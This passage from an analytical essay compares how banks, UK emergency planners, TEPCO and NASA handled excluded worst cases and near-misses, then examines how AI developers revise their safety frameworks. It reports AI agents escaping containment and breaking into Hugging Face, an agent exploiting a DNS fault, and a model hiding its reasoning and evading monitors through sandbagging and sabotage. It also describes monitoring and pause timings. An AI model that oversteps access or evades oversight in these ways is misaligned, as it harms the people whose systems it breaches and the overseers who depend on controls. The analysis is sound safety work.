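| The data are poor | The event may not have happened as recorded | Analysts treat an unknown risk as zero |
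| One event would dominate the estimate | The event is a recording error | The harm has a heavy tail, so a few events really do make up most of it |
| No affordable measure would help | Planners are choosing between protective measures | Someone is deciding whether to go ahead at all |
| The case lies outside the institution's remit | Another body is responsible for it | Nobody is |

The fourth reason depends more than the others on which decision is being made. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall can ignore a 30-metre wave if no affordable wall could stop it, but a government choosing where to build a power station can't, because it could pick a site the wave wouldn't reach.

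When an institution leaves out the worst case, critics often suspect reasons that it did not give. A safeguard against that case may cost too much. Writing the case down may alarm a company's customers or give a future court evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Competitors that ignore the case can also release their products sooner.

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compared the safety and legal documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and inferred four filters that decide which risks a company includes in its own framework. The filters are whether the risk is measurable, whether it is severe, whether it is auditable, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors. The first three resemble reasons that companies state openly. The fourth is mostly an inference about motives, though Anthropic cites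 competition in one case below. Maynard developed the paper from a draft by Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

Someone judging whether a company should leave out the worst cases rarely needs to determine the company's motive. A company with a selfish motive can still have a sound reason, and an outsider can check that reason against the facts.

### Past losses at banks

Banking has the most detailed rules on this question. Banks lose money through fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and other mishaps, which regulators call operational risk. International standards, which BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, publishes, require banks to hold capital against such losses. BIS gives the requirement as a component based on the size of the bank's business, times a multiplier based on its past losses:

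multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / business component)^0.8)

The average normally covers ten years. Suppose a bank has a business component of €1 billion and lost €1 billion over the ten years, half of it in a single fraud. Its average loss is €100 million a year, its multiplier is 1.13 and it must hold €1.13 billion. Excluding the fraud halves the average to €50 million and lowers the multiplier to 0.92. The requirement then falls by about €210 million, so the bank has a strong incentive to argue that the fraud is no longer relevant.

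A bank can argue to its supervisor that a past loss is no longer relevant to its risks, and the supervisor may approve leaving it out of the record. BIS says such exclusions should be rare. The supervisor considers whether the cause of the loss could occur in other parts of the bank. For a settled lawsuit, the bank has to show that it faces no similar legal exposure and that the loss is not relevant to anything it still does. The loss must stay in the record for a minimum period, for example three years, before it can be excluded, unless the bank has sold the business where it occurred. The bank must publish the number and total amount of its exclusions.

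A supervisor also sets a minimum size for losses that a bank can ask to exclude, such as 5% of its average losses. This saves work on trivial requests, but it limits the procedure to losses large enough to affect the result.

BIS gives an example of a request to leave out losses that should fail. When regulators replaced the benchmark interest rates used in millions of contracts, banks that had not updated their contracts could lose money. The reform happened only once, but BIS does not accept that the losses meet the test of being one-off and irrelevant to the future, with no remaining exposure. A bank may still hold old contracts, for instance, and keep losing money on them.

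A bank whose loss records fall below the standard must hold capital equal to at least the full business component, and BIS allows the supervisor to impose a multiplier above 1. The bank in the example therefore could not reach the lower figure of €0.92 billion by keeping poor records either.

The European Union went further and took past losses out of the formula for every bank. It used an option in the standards to set the multiplier to 1, explaining in its legislation that it wanted simpler rules and equal treatment across the Union. The British supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, made the same choice. The bank in the example would therefore hold €1 billion with or without the fraud. Under this formula, neither arguing for an exclusion nor preventing the next fraud would reduce that amount. Canada kept loss history in its calculation, according to ORX, an association through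 which banks share data on operational losses.

The European Union still requires large banks to calculate their annual losses, under detailed rules that the European Banking Authority set out in *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss* (2025). Supervisors can therefore see a bad year even though it doesn't change the formula. An AI regulator could likewise leave near-misses out of a formula it did not trust and still require companies to report them.

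### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies using a reasonable worst case for each hazard, a scenario meant to be severe but plausible. It leaves out more extreme versions to keep preparations in proportion. Hospitals and councils have limited budgets, and a planner who assumed the worst imaginable flood, epidemic and power failure would have no sensible way to divide the money.

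The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register gave a reasonable worst case of up to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and up to 100 for other new infectious diseases. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, which is over 2,000 times the worst case for other new infectious diseases but well below the one for influenza.

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had anticipated enough deaths, but they expected influenza. Their plan focused on coping with the effects of a disease that had already spread and gave little attention to stopping it. The Inquiry criticised the reliance on single scenarios and recommended assessing a wider range.

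The damage came from leaving out a large outbreak of a new disease other than influenza, on the assumption that any such outbreak would stay small. Making the influenza scenario more severe would not have corrected this omission, which was hard to notice because the register listed a very severe pandemic a few lines away. A company that plans for one devastating cyberattack could likewise believe, wrongly, that it has covered cyber risk.

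### The Jogan tsunami

In 869, the Jogan earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the plain around Sendai. A court chronicle mentions the tsunami, and from the 1980s geologists found sand it had left several kilometres inland. By the late 2000s, they had found enough of these deposits to model the earthquake.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on the coast south of Sendai, for waves of about 6 metres. Its method relied mainly on better-documented earthquakes from the past 400 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tried other assumptions. When they modelled the Jogan earthquake, they got waves of about 9 metres at the plant. When they assumed that a large earthquake of a kind recorded further north happened off Fukushima, they got nearly 16 metres.

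TEPCO did not build defences against either wave, saying the science was unsettled. It asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter. A government seismologist raised the Jogan earthquake at a regulator's meeting in 2009. In March 2011, before the study had produced a new design standard, a tsunami flooded the plant to about 15 metres above sea level. The flood disabled most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors melted down.

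The record of the 869 Jogan tsunami would not have been enough on its own to predict a flood that deep. Waves of 9 metres would have swamped the seawater pumps near the shore, but the ground around the reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The record still showed that the 6-metre design was unsafe, and a serious response might have led to protected pumps or a generator on higher ground. If such a tsunami came once in 1,000 years on average, a plant that ran for 40 years had about a 4% chance of being hit by one.

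Japan's parliamentary investigation (2012) called the Fukushima accident man-made. It inferred that TEPCO had resisted stricter rules in general because they would have interrupted its plants' operations and weakened its position in lawsuits. Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the forecasts were reliable enough to oblige the company to act.

TEPCO was right that the data were poor, but its engineers had two estimates above the design height, and uncertainty between 9 and 16 metres did not justify planning for 6. TEPCO could reasonably ask for more research, but it was wrong to keep the old figure in the meantime without adding temporary protection or setting a date by which it would act if the experts had not finished.

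### Disaster rankings

Governments also compare hazards to decide which to prepare for first. *Disaster risk analysis part 2* reviews the methods emergency managers use for this and finds a systematic bias towards underestimating risk, partly because the methods do not account properly for rare events. Including these events can be hard because the data are often missing.

In the first part of the same study, the costliest of the 100 most expensive American weather disasters accounts for 16% of their total cost, and the deadliest of the 100 worst explosions accounts for 17% of the deaths. An analyst who left out the costliest weather disaster would get 84% of the true total and would have to raise that figure by 19% to correct it.

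An error of 16% is small compared with the other uncertainties in most risk estimates, but it can still change a ranking, because leaving out the largest events lowers the total more for hazards with heavier tails. Suppose, with invented figures, that storms have cost $100 billion, including one storm that cost $16 billion, and that floods have cost $90 billion, with no flood above $2 billion. Storms rank first, but if analysts leave out every event above $10 billion as unrepresentative, the storm total falls to $84 billion and floods rank first.

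The 16% figure also understates how much an analyst can miss by leaving out extremes, because it comes from past disasters, and a future storm could be worse than any on record.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

AI frameworks contain several apparent exclusions. The reasons for them vary a good deal in quality, and in some cases the company gives none.

The clearest omission is cyber risk in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 listed advanced cyberattacks as a danger Anthropic was still assessing, and Anterola and colleagues quote the company's statement that the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but no entry for cyberattacks. It also drops radiological and nuclear weapons.

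Neither the policy nor its list of changes explains why. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This inference fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would not qualify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks it odd to leave them out.

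Anthropic dropped a public statement that it was working towards a cyber limit, though it had never set one. It still tests its models for cyber abilities, and it covers cyber offence in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic therefore counts cyber offence as a catastrophic harm under a law whose threshold is $1 billion in damage, but leaves it out of its own policy, which has a higher bar.

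The omission has also remained after the evidence changed. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack described earlier. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has no cyber threshold. There may be a good reason for this, but unless Anthropic puts it in writing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new results contradict it.

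The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, with its own scale from low to critical. According to Maynard, OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because it did not fit a framework for preventing severe harms, which the company now defined by the casualty and damage figures given earlier. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which have no published thresholds.

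In May 2026, OpenAI brought back much of the topic of persuasion as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased, and attributes the return to regulators. OpenAI had a legitimate reason, about scope, for dropping persuasion, but it would have been more convincing if the company had also shown that persuasion could not cause harm on the scale it had just defined, for example by contributing to political violence.

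### States and insiders

A company can also leave some attackers out of its security standard. Before May 2025, Anthropic's standard for models above the lower weapons threshold excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. That month, in version 2.2, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control.

Anthropic's list of changes gives two reasons. The first is that the feared weapons scenario requires many people to have access to an unprotected model, which Anthropic thought more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's refusals on almost any request, than from theft. The second is that few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they made little difference to the risk. For its threshold on automated research, Anthropic was concerned about sabotage by the AI system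 itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

These are proper reasons, specific enough for an outsider to test. But the argument about the number of employees is weak, because it concerns how often a theft might happen rather than how much harm would follow. A thief who published the model's parameters would give many people an unprotected copy at once, which is the scenario Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic could answer that a thief would probably keep the model secret, as a state might, but it would need evidence for that.

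Anthropic first applied the standard eight days after this change, when it released Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests that the company may have narrowed the standard to be able to meet it, though the published reasons neither confirm nor rule this out. A better objection is that the standard had to protect every later model up to the next threshold. The last of these models would be much more valuable to a thief than the first, so a reason that was sound for the first might not be sound for the last.

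Version 3.4 mentions state actors mainly in the measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. For models that can automate research, it recommends security strong enough to keep even teams backed by leading states from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the highest level of security is currently impossible. This is the argument that no feasible measure would help, and it is a fair reason not to promise the measure. However, the estimate used to decide whether to build the model should still include the possibility of theft by a state.

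### Risks that competitors already pose

The clauses described earlier let companies relax safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model without them. These clauses leave out the danger that would exist anyway. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened its version. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

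Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it could loosen if others were careless. Now it begins with more modest ones, and promises to delay its most capable models to put stronger safeguards in place only if it has a clear lead or all its main competitors have strong safeguards too. Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models.

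thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this reasoning an excuse. Williams and Freund largely accept it. They add that the old policy rewarded a company for denying that its model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a costly pause. An exclusion written into the policy is at least visible, while a company that shades its test results to avoid a threshold leaves nothing for outsiders to examine.

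Whatever its merits, this reason lets total risk creep up when several companies use it, because each can truthfully report that it adds only a little. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company's regular risk reports must describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even if its own share is small. If an argument about competitors is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the decision also needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. But the policy does not name a level of absolute risk at which the company would stop.

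### Tests with the safeguards off

Many of the recorded events of 2026 happened in tests where some safeguards were off. No rule in Anthropic's policy allows a company to ignore them for that reason, though a company could be tempted to. Anthropic requires its risk reports to set out test results and any other evidence it considered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It had therefore not dismissed all the bad news of the preceding months.

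Legal definitions exclude events more often than analysts deliberately do. SB 53 and the EU's rules mostly define a reportable incident as one that caused harm, so an analyst who relied only on reports made under them would leave out most near-misses without deciding to.

There is a good argument for treating bad test runs separately, since test conditions differ from ordinary use, but it applies equally to the runs in which nothing went wrong. An analyst who drops the British institute's ten bad runs as unrealistic and keeps the other 112 gets a failure rate of zero. If the test is irrelevant to ordinary use, the analyst should drop all 122 runs and report no estimate from them.

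Safeguards are also sometimes off outside tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off. A test without filters reflects the conditions of those exchanges more realistically than a test with them.

Several companies also blamed their incidents on badly configured tests. Engineers can fix a specific fault such as a wrongly connected test machine, but when different companies make similar mistakes in the same few months, the cause is wider than one machine. A bank that gave this excuse would not satisfy a supervisor who asked whether the cause could occur elsewhere.

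### When leaving something out improves the estimate

Some exclusions make an estimate more accurate. A retired model's successor may not have the same faults, and some recorded events turn out to be false reports or duplicates. If repairs never lowered the estimate, a company trying to get under a threshold would also have less reason to make them.

The main argument against exclusions is that people ask to remove unusually bad periods but never unusually quiet ones. Suppose a company has four near-misses a quarter on average, with only chance differences between quarters, and each year it drops the worst quarter as unrepresentative. The average of the other three will be about 3.3, or 18% too low, even if the company has a believable explanation for every quarter it dropped.

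A repaired fault is no longer a reason to expect the same fault again, but it is still evidence of how often faults arise and how long they go unnoticed. American nuclear regulators keep precursors in their historical totals after the plant has repaired the fault. The damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse will not fail now, but the case is still evidence of how far inspectors can let corrosion go.

An analyst can take account of both arguments by removing the old fault from the estimate and adding an allowance for new faults of the same kind. The allowance will often be smaller than the number it replaces, so the company gets some credit for its repair. It should be zero only if the activity that produced the fault has ended.

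### A procedure for judging an exclusion

Most of the parts of a sensible procedure already exist in the banking rules:

1. The company writes down which event it wants to exclude, and why, before it recalculates the risk.
2. It proves that the cause is gone, both where the event happened and anywhere else it could occur.
3. Someone who does not benefit from the exclusion approves it.
4. The exclusion has an expiry date, and also ends if the same kind of event happens again or a new model replaces the one the company studied.
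5. The company publishes the estimate with the event and without it.

The expiry date is the main addition to the banking rules. Those rules need one less because a bank's old losses eventually drop out of the ten-year average. AI models change within months, and so does the evidence for excluding a case. TEPCO's request for more study also shows the need for a rule about what happens if the deadline passes. The sensible default is to return the excluded case to the estimate.

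The second step has to change when the reason for leaving out a case is not a repair. If the data are poor, the company should give a range and check whether its decision would still hold at the upper end. If the case is outside its remit, the company should name the responsible body and confirm that this body agrees it is responsible. If no affordable measure exists, the company can leave the case out of its safeguards plan but must still consider it when deciding on release. If the case came from a test under unusual conditions, the company should identify which condition caused the result and, if it is safe, repeat the test without that condition.

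The developer in the opening example can apply the procedure to its own log. Taken at face value, the eleven near-misses imply a 2.2% chance of a billion-dollar loss each year, so each accounts for 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that seven of the eleven came from one old backup folder. The folder contained passwords, and the agent's account had access to it by mistake. Engineers have now closed the folder, and the managers want to exclude the seven events. That would leave four near-misses and an annual risk of 0.8%, so the release would pass.

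The written reason for leaving out the seven events is that their cause has been fixed. But they had two causes: a folder that should have been closed, and an agent that followed what it found there to systems outside its task. The engineers fixed only the first. The 1% limit allows five near-misses in six months, and the other events already account for four. So the developer has to show that closing the folder has cut the seven to one at most.

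By the rule of three, the developer would need to go a year and a half, or three six-month periods, without such an event to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in six months. It can get evidence faster by repeating the tasks. If staff ran 700 sessions in six months of the kind that led the agent to the folder, the limit corresponds to one event in 700 sessions, and about 2,100 sessions without an event would give the same confidence. These sessions should use varied tasks, since repeating one harmless task 2,100 times would prove very little. Engineers should also search the company's other systems for folders with the same mistake.

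Even if the sessions produce no events and the search finds nothing, the reviewer should still ask how often a new mistake of this kind will appear. The developer found one in six months, which is too few to establish a rate. If it assumes one new mistake every two years, each producing seven near-misses in the six months before someone fixes it, the allowance is seven near-misses spread over four six-month periods, or 1.75 per period.

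| What the estimate includes | Near-misses per six months | Chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven events | 11 | 2.2% |
| Four events, with the folder's seven excluded | 4 | 0.8% |
| Four events, plus an allowance for new mistakes | 5.75 | 1.15% |

The reviewer should refuse the exclusion the managers asked for and accept the third row. The release would still fail, but by much less. To pass, the developer would need either evidence that such mistakes happen no more than once in three and a half years or a way to catch them sooner. For example, a weekly automatic search for exposed passwords might reduce the near-misses from each mistake from seven to one or two. With two, the allowance would fall to 0.5 and the risk to 0.9%. The developer would publish all three rows, the reason for the exclusion and the date it ends.

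## Revising a threshold after a near-miss

The developer in the opening example ended up with a 1.15% annual chance of a billion-dollar loss, against a limit of 1%. A weekly search for exposed passwords would bring the estimate down to 0.9%. The managers could instead raise the limit to 1.2%. Either change would let the release go ahead, but only the search would reduce the risk.

### Four things a near-miss can change

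After a near-miss, a company can change its estimate of the risk, its threshold, the safeguards it requires at a tier, or the tests that show whether a model has reached that tier. It may announce several of these changes at once, so it helps to know what evidence supports each:

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| Near-misses were more frequent, or closer to harm, than the analysts assumed | The estimated risk |
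| Retesting shows that the model was more capable than its score | The tests |
| The score was right, and a model with that score still got out of control | The capability threshold |
| The model was in the right tier, but the tier's safeguards failed | The required safeguards |
| People now find the same chance of harm less acceptable | The risk threshold |

A near-miss rarely justifies changing a risk threshold. Eleven sessions in which an agent found credentials are evidence about how likely a loss is, but the threshold depends on how much risk people should accept. People do sometimes realize after an event that they mind a harm more than they had thought, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

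Companies derive capability thresholds from estimates that can turn out wrong, but a near-miss can also result from a faulty test. Suppose a company runs agents without live monitoring if they score below 60 on a hacking test, and an agent that scored 45 escapes. The company should test the same agent again, with better tools and more attempts. If it now scores 70, the original test understated its ability and the threshold of 60 may be fine. If it still scores 45, the threshold is too high. A company that cut the threshold to 40 without retesting could have the same accident again, with an agent that scores 35 on the faulty test but would score 70 on the better one.

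### The space shuttle's O-rings

A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and in the original design, gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all.

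Engineers had found damaged O-rings in recovered space shuttle boosters since 1981. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to see some erosion as normal. In one case, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in experiments, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that any erosion meant something was wrong, because the rings were not designed to erode. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

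In 1985, after gas burned through a ring in another booster joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. The booster manager then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission found that the senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The night before the launch, with a temperature of about 31°F expected, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier launch. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The discussion of temperature had concentrated on the seven flights with damaged rings, which included both warm and cool launches and showed no obvious pattern. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley added the flights without damage:

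| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle" (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure in the shuttle's booster joints was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 13% is uncertain because no shuttle had launched near that temperature before, but the number of damaged O-rings on earlier flights was reason enough to wait for a warmer day.

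Feynman also found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger were too few to settle the disagreement between the engineers and the managers. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the flights favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. The damaged rings were much better evidence. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

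### Why people take comfort from near-misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who studied decisions at NASA, tested in experiments whether people treat near-misses as successes. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission succeeded and others that the flaw destroyed it. A third group read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. This group rated the manager about as highly as those who read of a clean success.

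In another experiment, participants drove a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe storm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Having survived storms can be legitimate evidence that storms are less dangerous than people feared. But both groups said they knew the risk was 40%, so the near-misses had raised the amount of risk participants would accept, not lowered their estimate of it. Accepting more risk is the change that a near-miss justifies least.

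Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the way a near-miss is described can reverse its effect on people's precautions. People took fewer precautions against the next hazard when they thought of the near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling.

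These were hypothetical choices, but there is some evidence from real companies. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines improved after near-misses whose danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. The later studies share authors with the first, so they extend the finding to new settings but don't independently replicate it.

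A company can describe the same six months in its log as "the safeguards stopped the agent eleven times out of eleven" or "the agent found forbidden credentials eleven times." If the company requires each entry to include the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed, managers have to consider both descriptions.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI gave two separate reasons for stronger safeguards and for a plan to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the second was the finding in August that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might be in the Critical tier for cybersecurity.

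Astra's rating came from tests. According to OpenAI, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser. Astra had no part in the July break-in, so OpenAI would have had the same grounds for the rating without that incident.

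The agents in the break-in mainly ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release and that was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. In terms of the earlier table, OpenAI misjudged the model's ability, and moving the boundary between High and Critical would not have corrected that error.

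OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

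This rule covers many more models, but staff must still judge how capable each one is. If they wrongly thought a research model was weaker than Sol, it could go unmonitored, as July's model did.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. By November it had decided to train these models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of isolation and says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to get through them.

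OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It stopped again on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

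The September event tested the new monitoring. The system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. If the alert was in the highest category, that was about two hours longer than August's rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but people still need to decide to use it.

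**Safety cases.** The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines for the safety cases that OpenAI called for in September. The guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do, and require work to stop if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to release.

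OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December, fifteen weeks after it announced the rewrite. The April 2025 version was still the latest public one, and no published threshold for High or Critical had changed. OpenAI did say in September that it had strengthened its "thresholds" for alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, but published no figures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.

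It made sense to change the safeguards before the tier definitions, given what had failed. But an outsider now has to combine a 2025 framework with a series of later posts to learn the current rules, and the posts don't say which of their requirements the new framework will make permanent.

The break-in was also only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and suggests that this may have been the main reason. If so, OpenAI might have paused some of its training even without the break-in.

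### How good is the evidence that the changes work?

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then taken two and a half hours to stop the work, as they did in September, they would still have stopped it more than a day before the break-in.

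A replay shows that the monitor can catch July's agents, but a newer model may be better at hiding. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had seen this mainly when it gave such instructions, and otherwise found Astra better at respecting restrictions.

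The company also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in, giving models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, so it is unclear how reassuring Astra's result is. By the rule of three, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 10% if there were 30 tests, but only up to 0.1% if there were 3,000.

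### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between the documents that accompanied Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. The increase followed the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, so it could be a response to them.

However, the timing doesn't show whether the rating rose because of the incidents or because the newer model is more capable. To find out, a company could rate the old model again using the new evidence. If Opus 5 is now also rated "low", the July rating was too optimistic, but if it is still "very low", the increase comes from the newer model. Anthropic's policy attaches no probabilities to these words, so the size of the increase is unclear either way.

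Since the policy also sets no level of risk at which Anthropic would stop, "low" may lead to the same decision as "very low".

A delay may have causes other than the incidents. Anthropic said it postponed the initial training of new models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

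### A procedure for revising the rules

The commitments that companies have already made, together with the American agencies' guidance on AI incidents, supply most of a workable procedure:

1. The company decides in advance which events will start a review.
2. When one occurs, it adds temporary safeguards and sets a date for a decision.
3. Someone outside the project investigates.
4. The investigators look for similar faults elsewhere.
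5. The company publishes what it will change, and why.
6. It states what evidence would allow it to relax the new rule.

METR notes that many companies promise to update their policies periodically. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI formally assesses its framework for Californian and European rules at least once a year. A yearly review is useful for slow changes, but the July break-in, Astra's rating and the September escape all happened within three months.

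The developer in the opening example could start a review when the number of near-misses in a six-month period reaches a set count. It had assumed two near-misses in six months. If they happen independently at that rate, six or more would occur by chance in only 1.7% of six-month periods, so six is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate is eleven in six months, there is a 96% chance of at least six near-misses in that time, and the sixth arrives after a little over three months on average. But if the rate has only doubled to four, there is a 79% chance of fewer than six, and the review would not start.

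The company therefore needs other triggers that don't depend on a count. These could include any near-miss that had more than a 5% chance of leading to serious harm, and any event that fits no scenario in the risk model. OpenAI already investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, according to 日本時事新聞. Any employee can propose an event for public disclosure, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems.

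A deadline for reviewing a threshold needs a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished in time, as TEPCO's unfinished study showed. OpenAI's August post gave no date for its new framework. The temporary safeguards should stay in place until the company decides on the threshold, so that managers who want to remove them have a reason to finish the review.

Investigators' independence depends on what they can see and publish. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July break-in. In November, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its models and systems for further assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

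thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that their access falls short of what Altman had promised, which was the access an employee has. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. That is an important protection, because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

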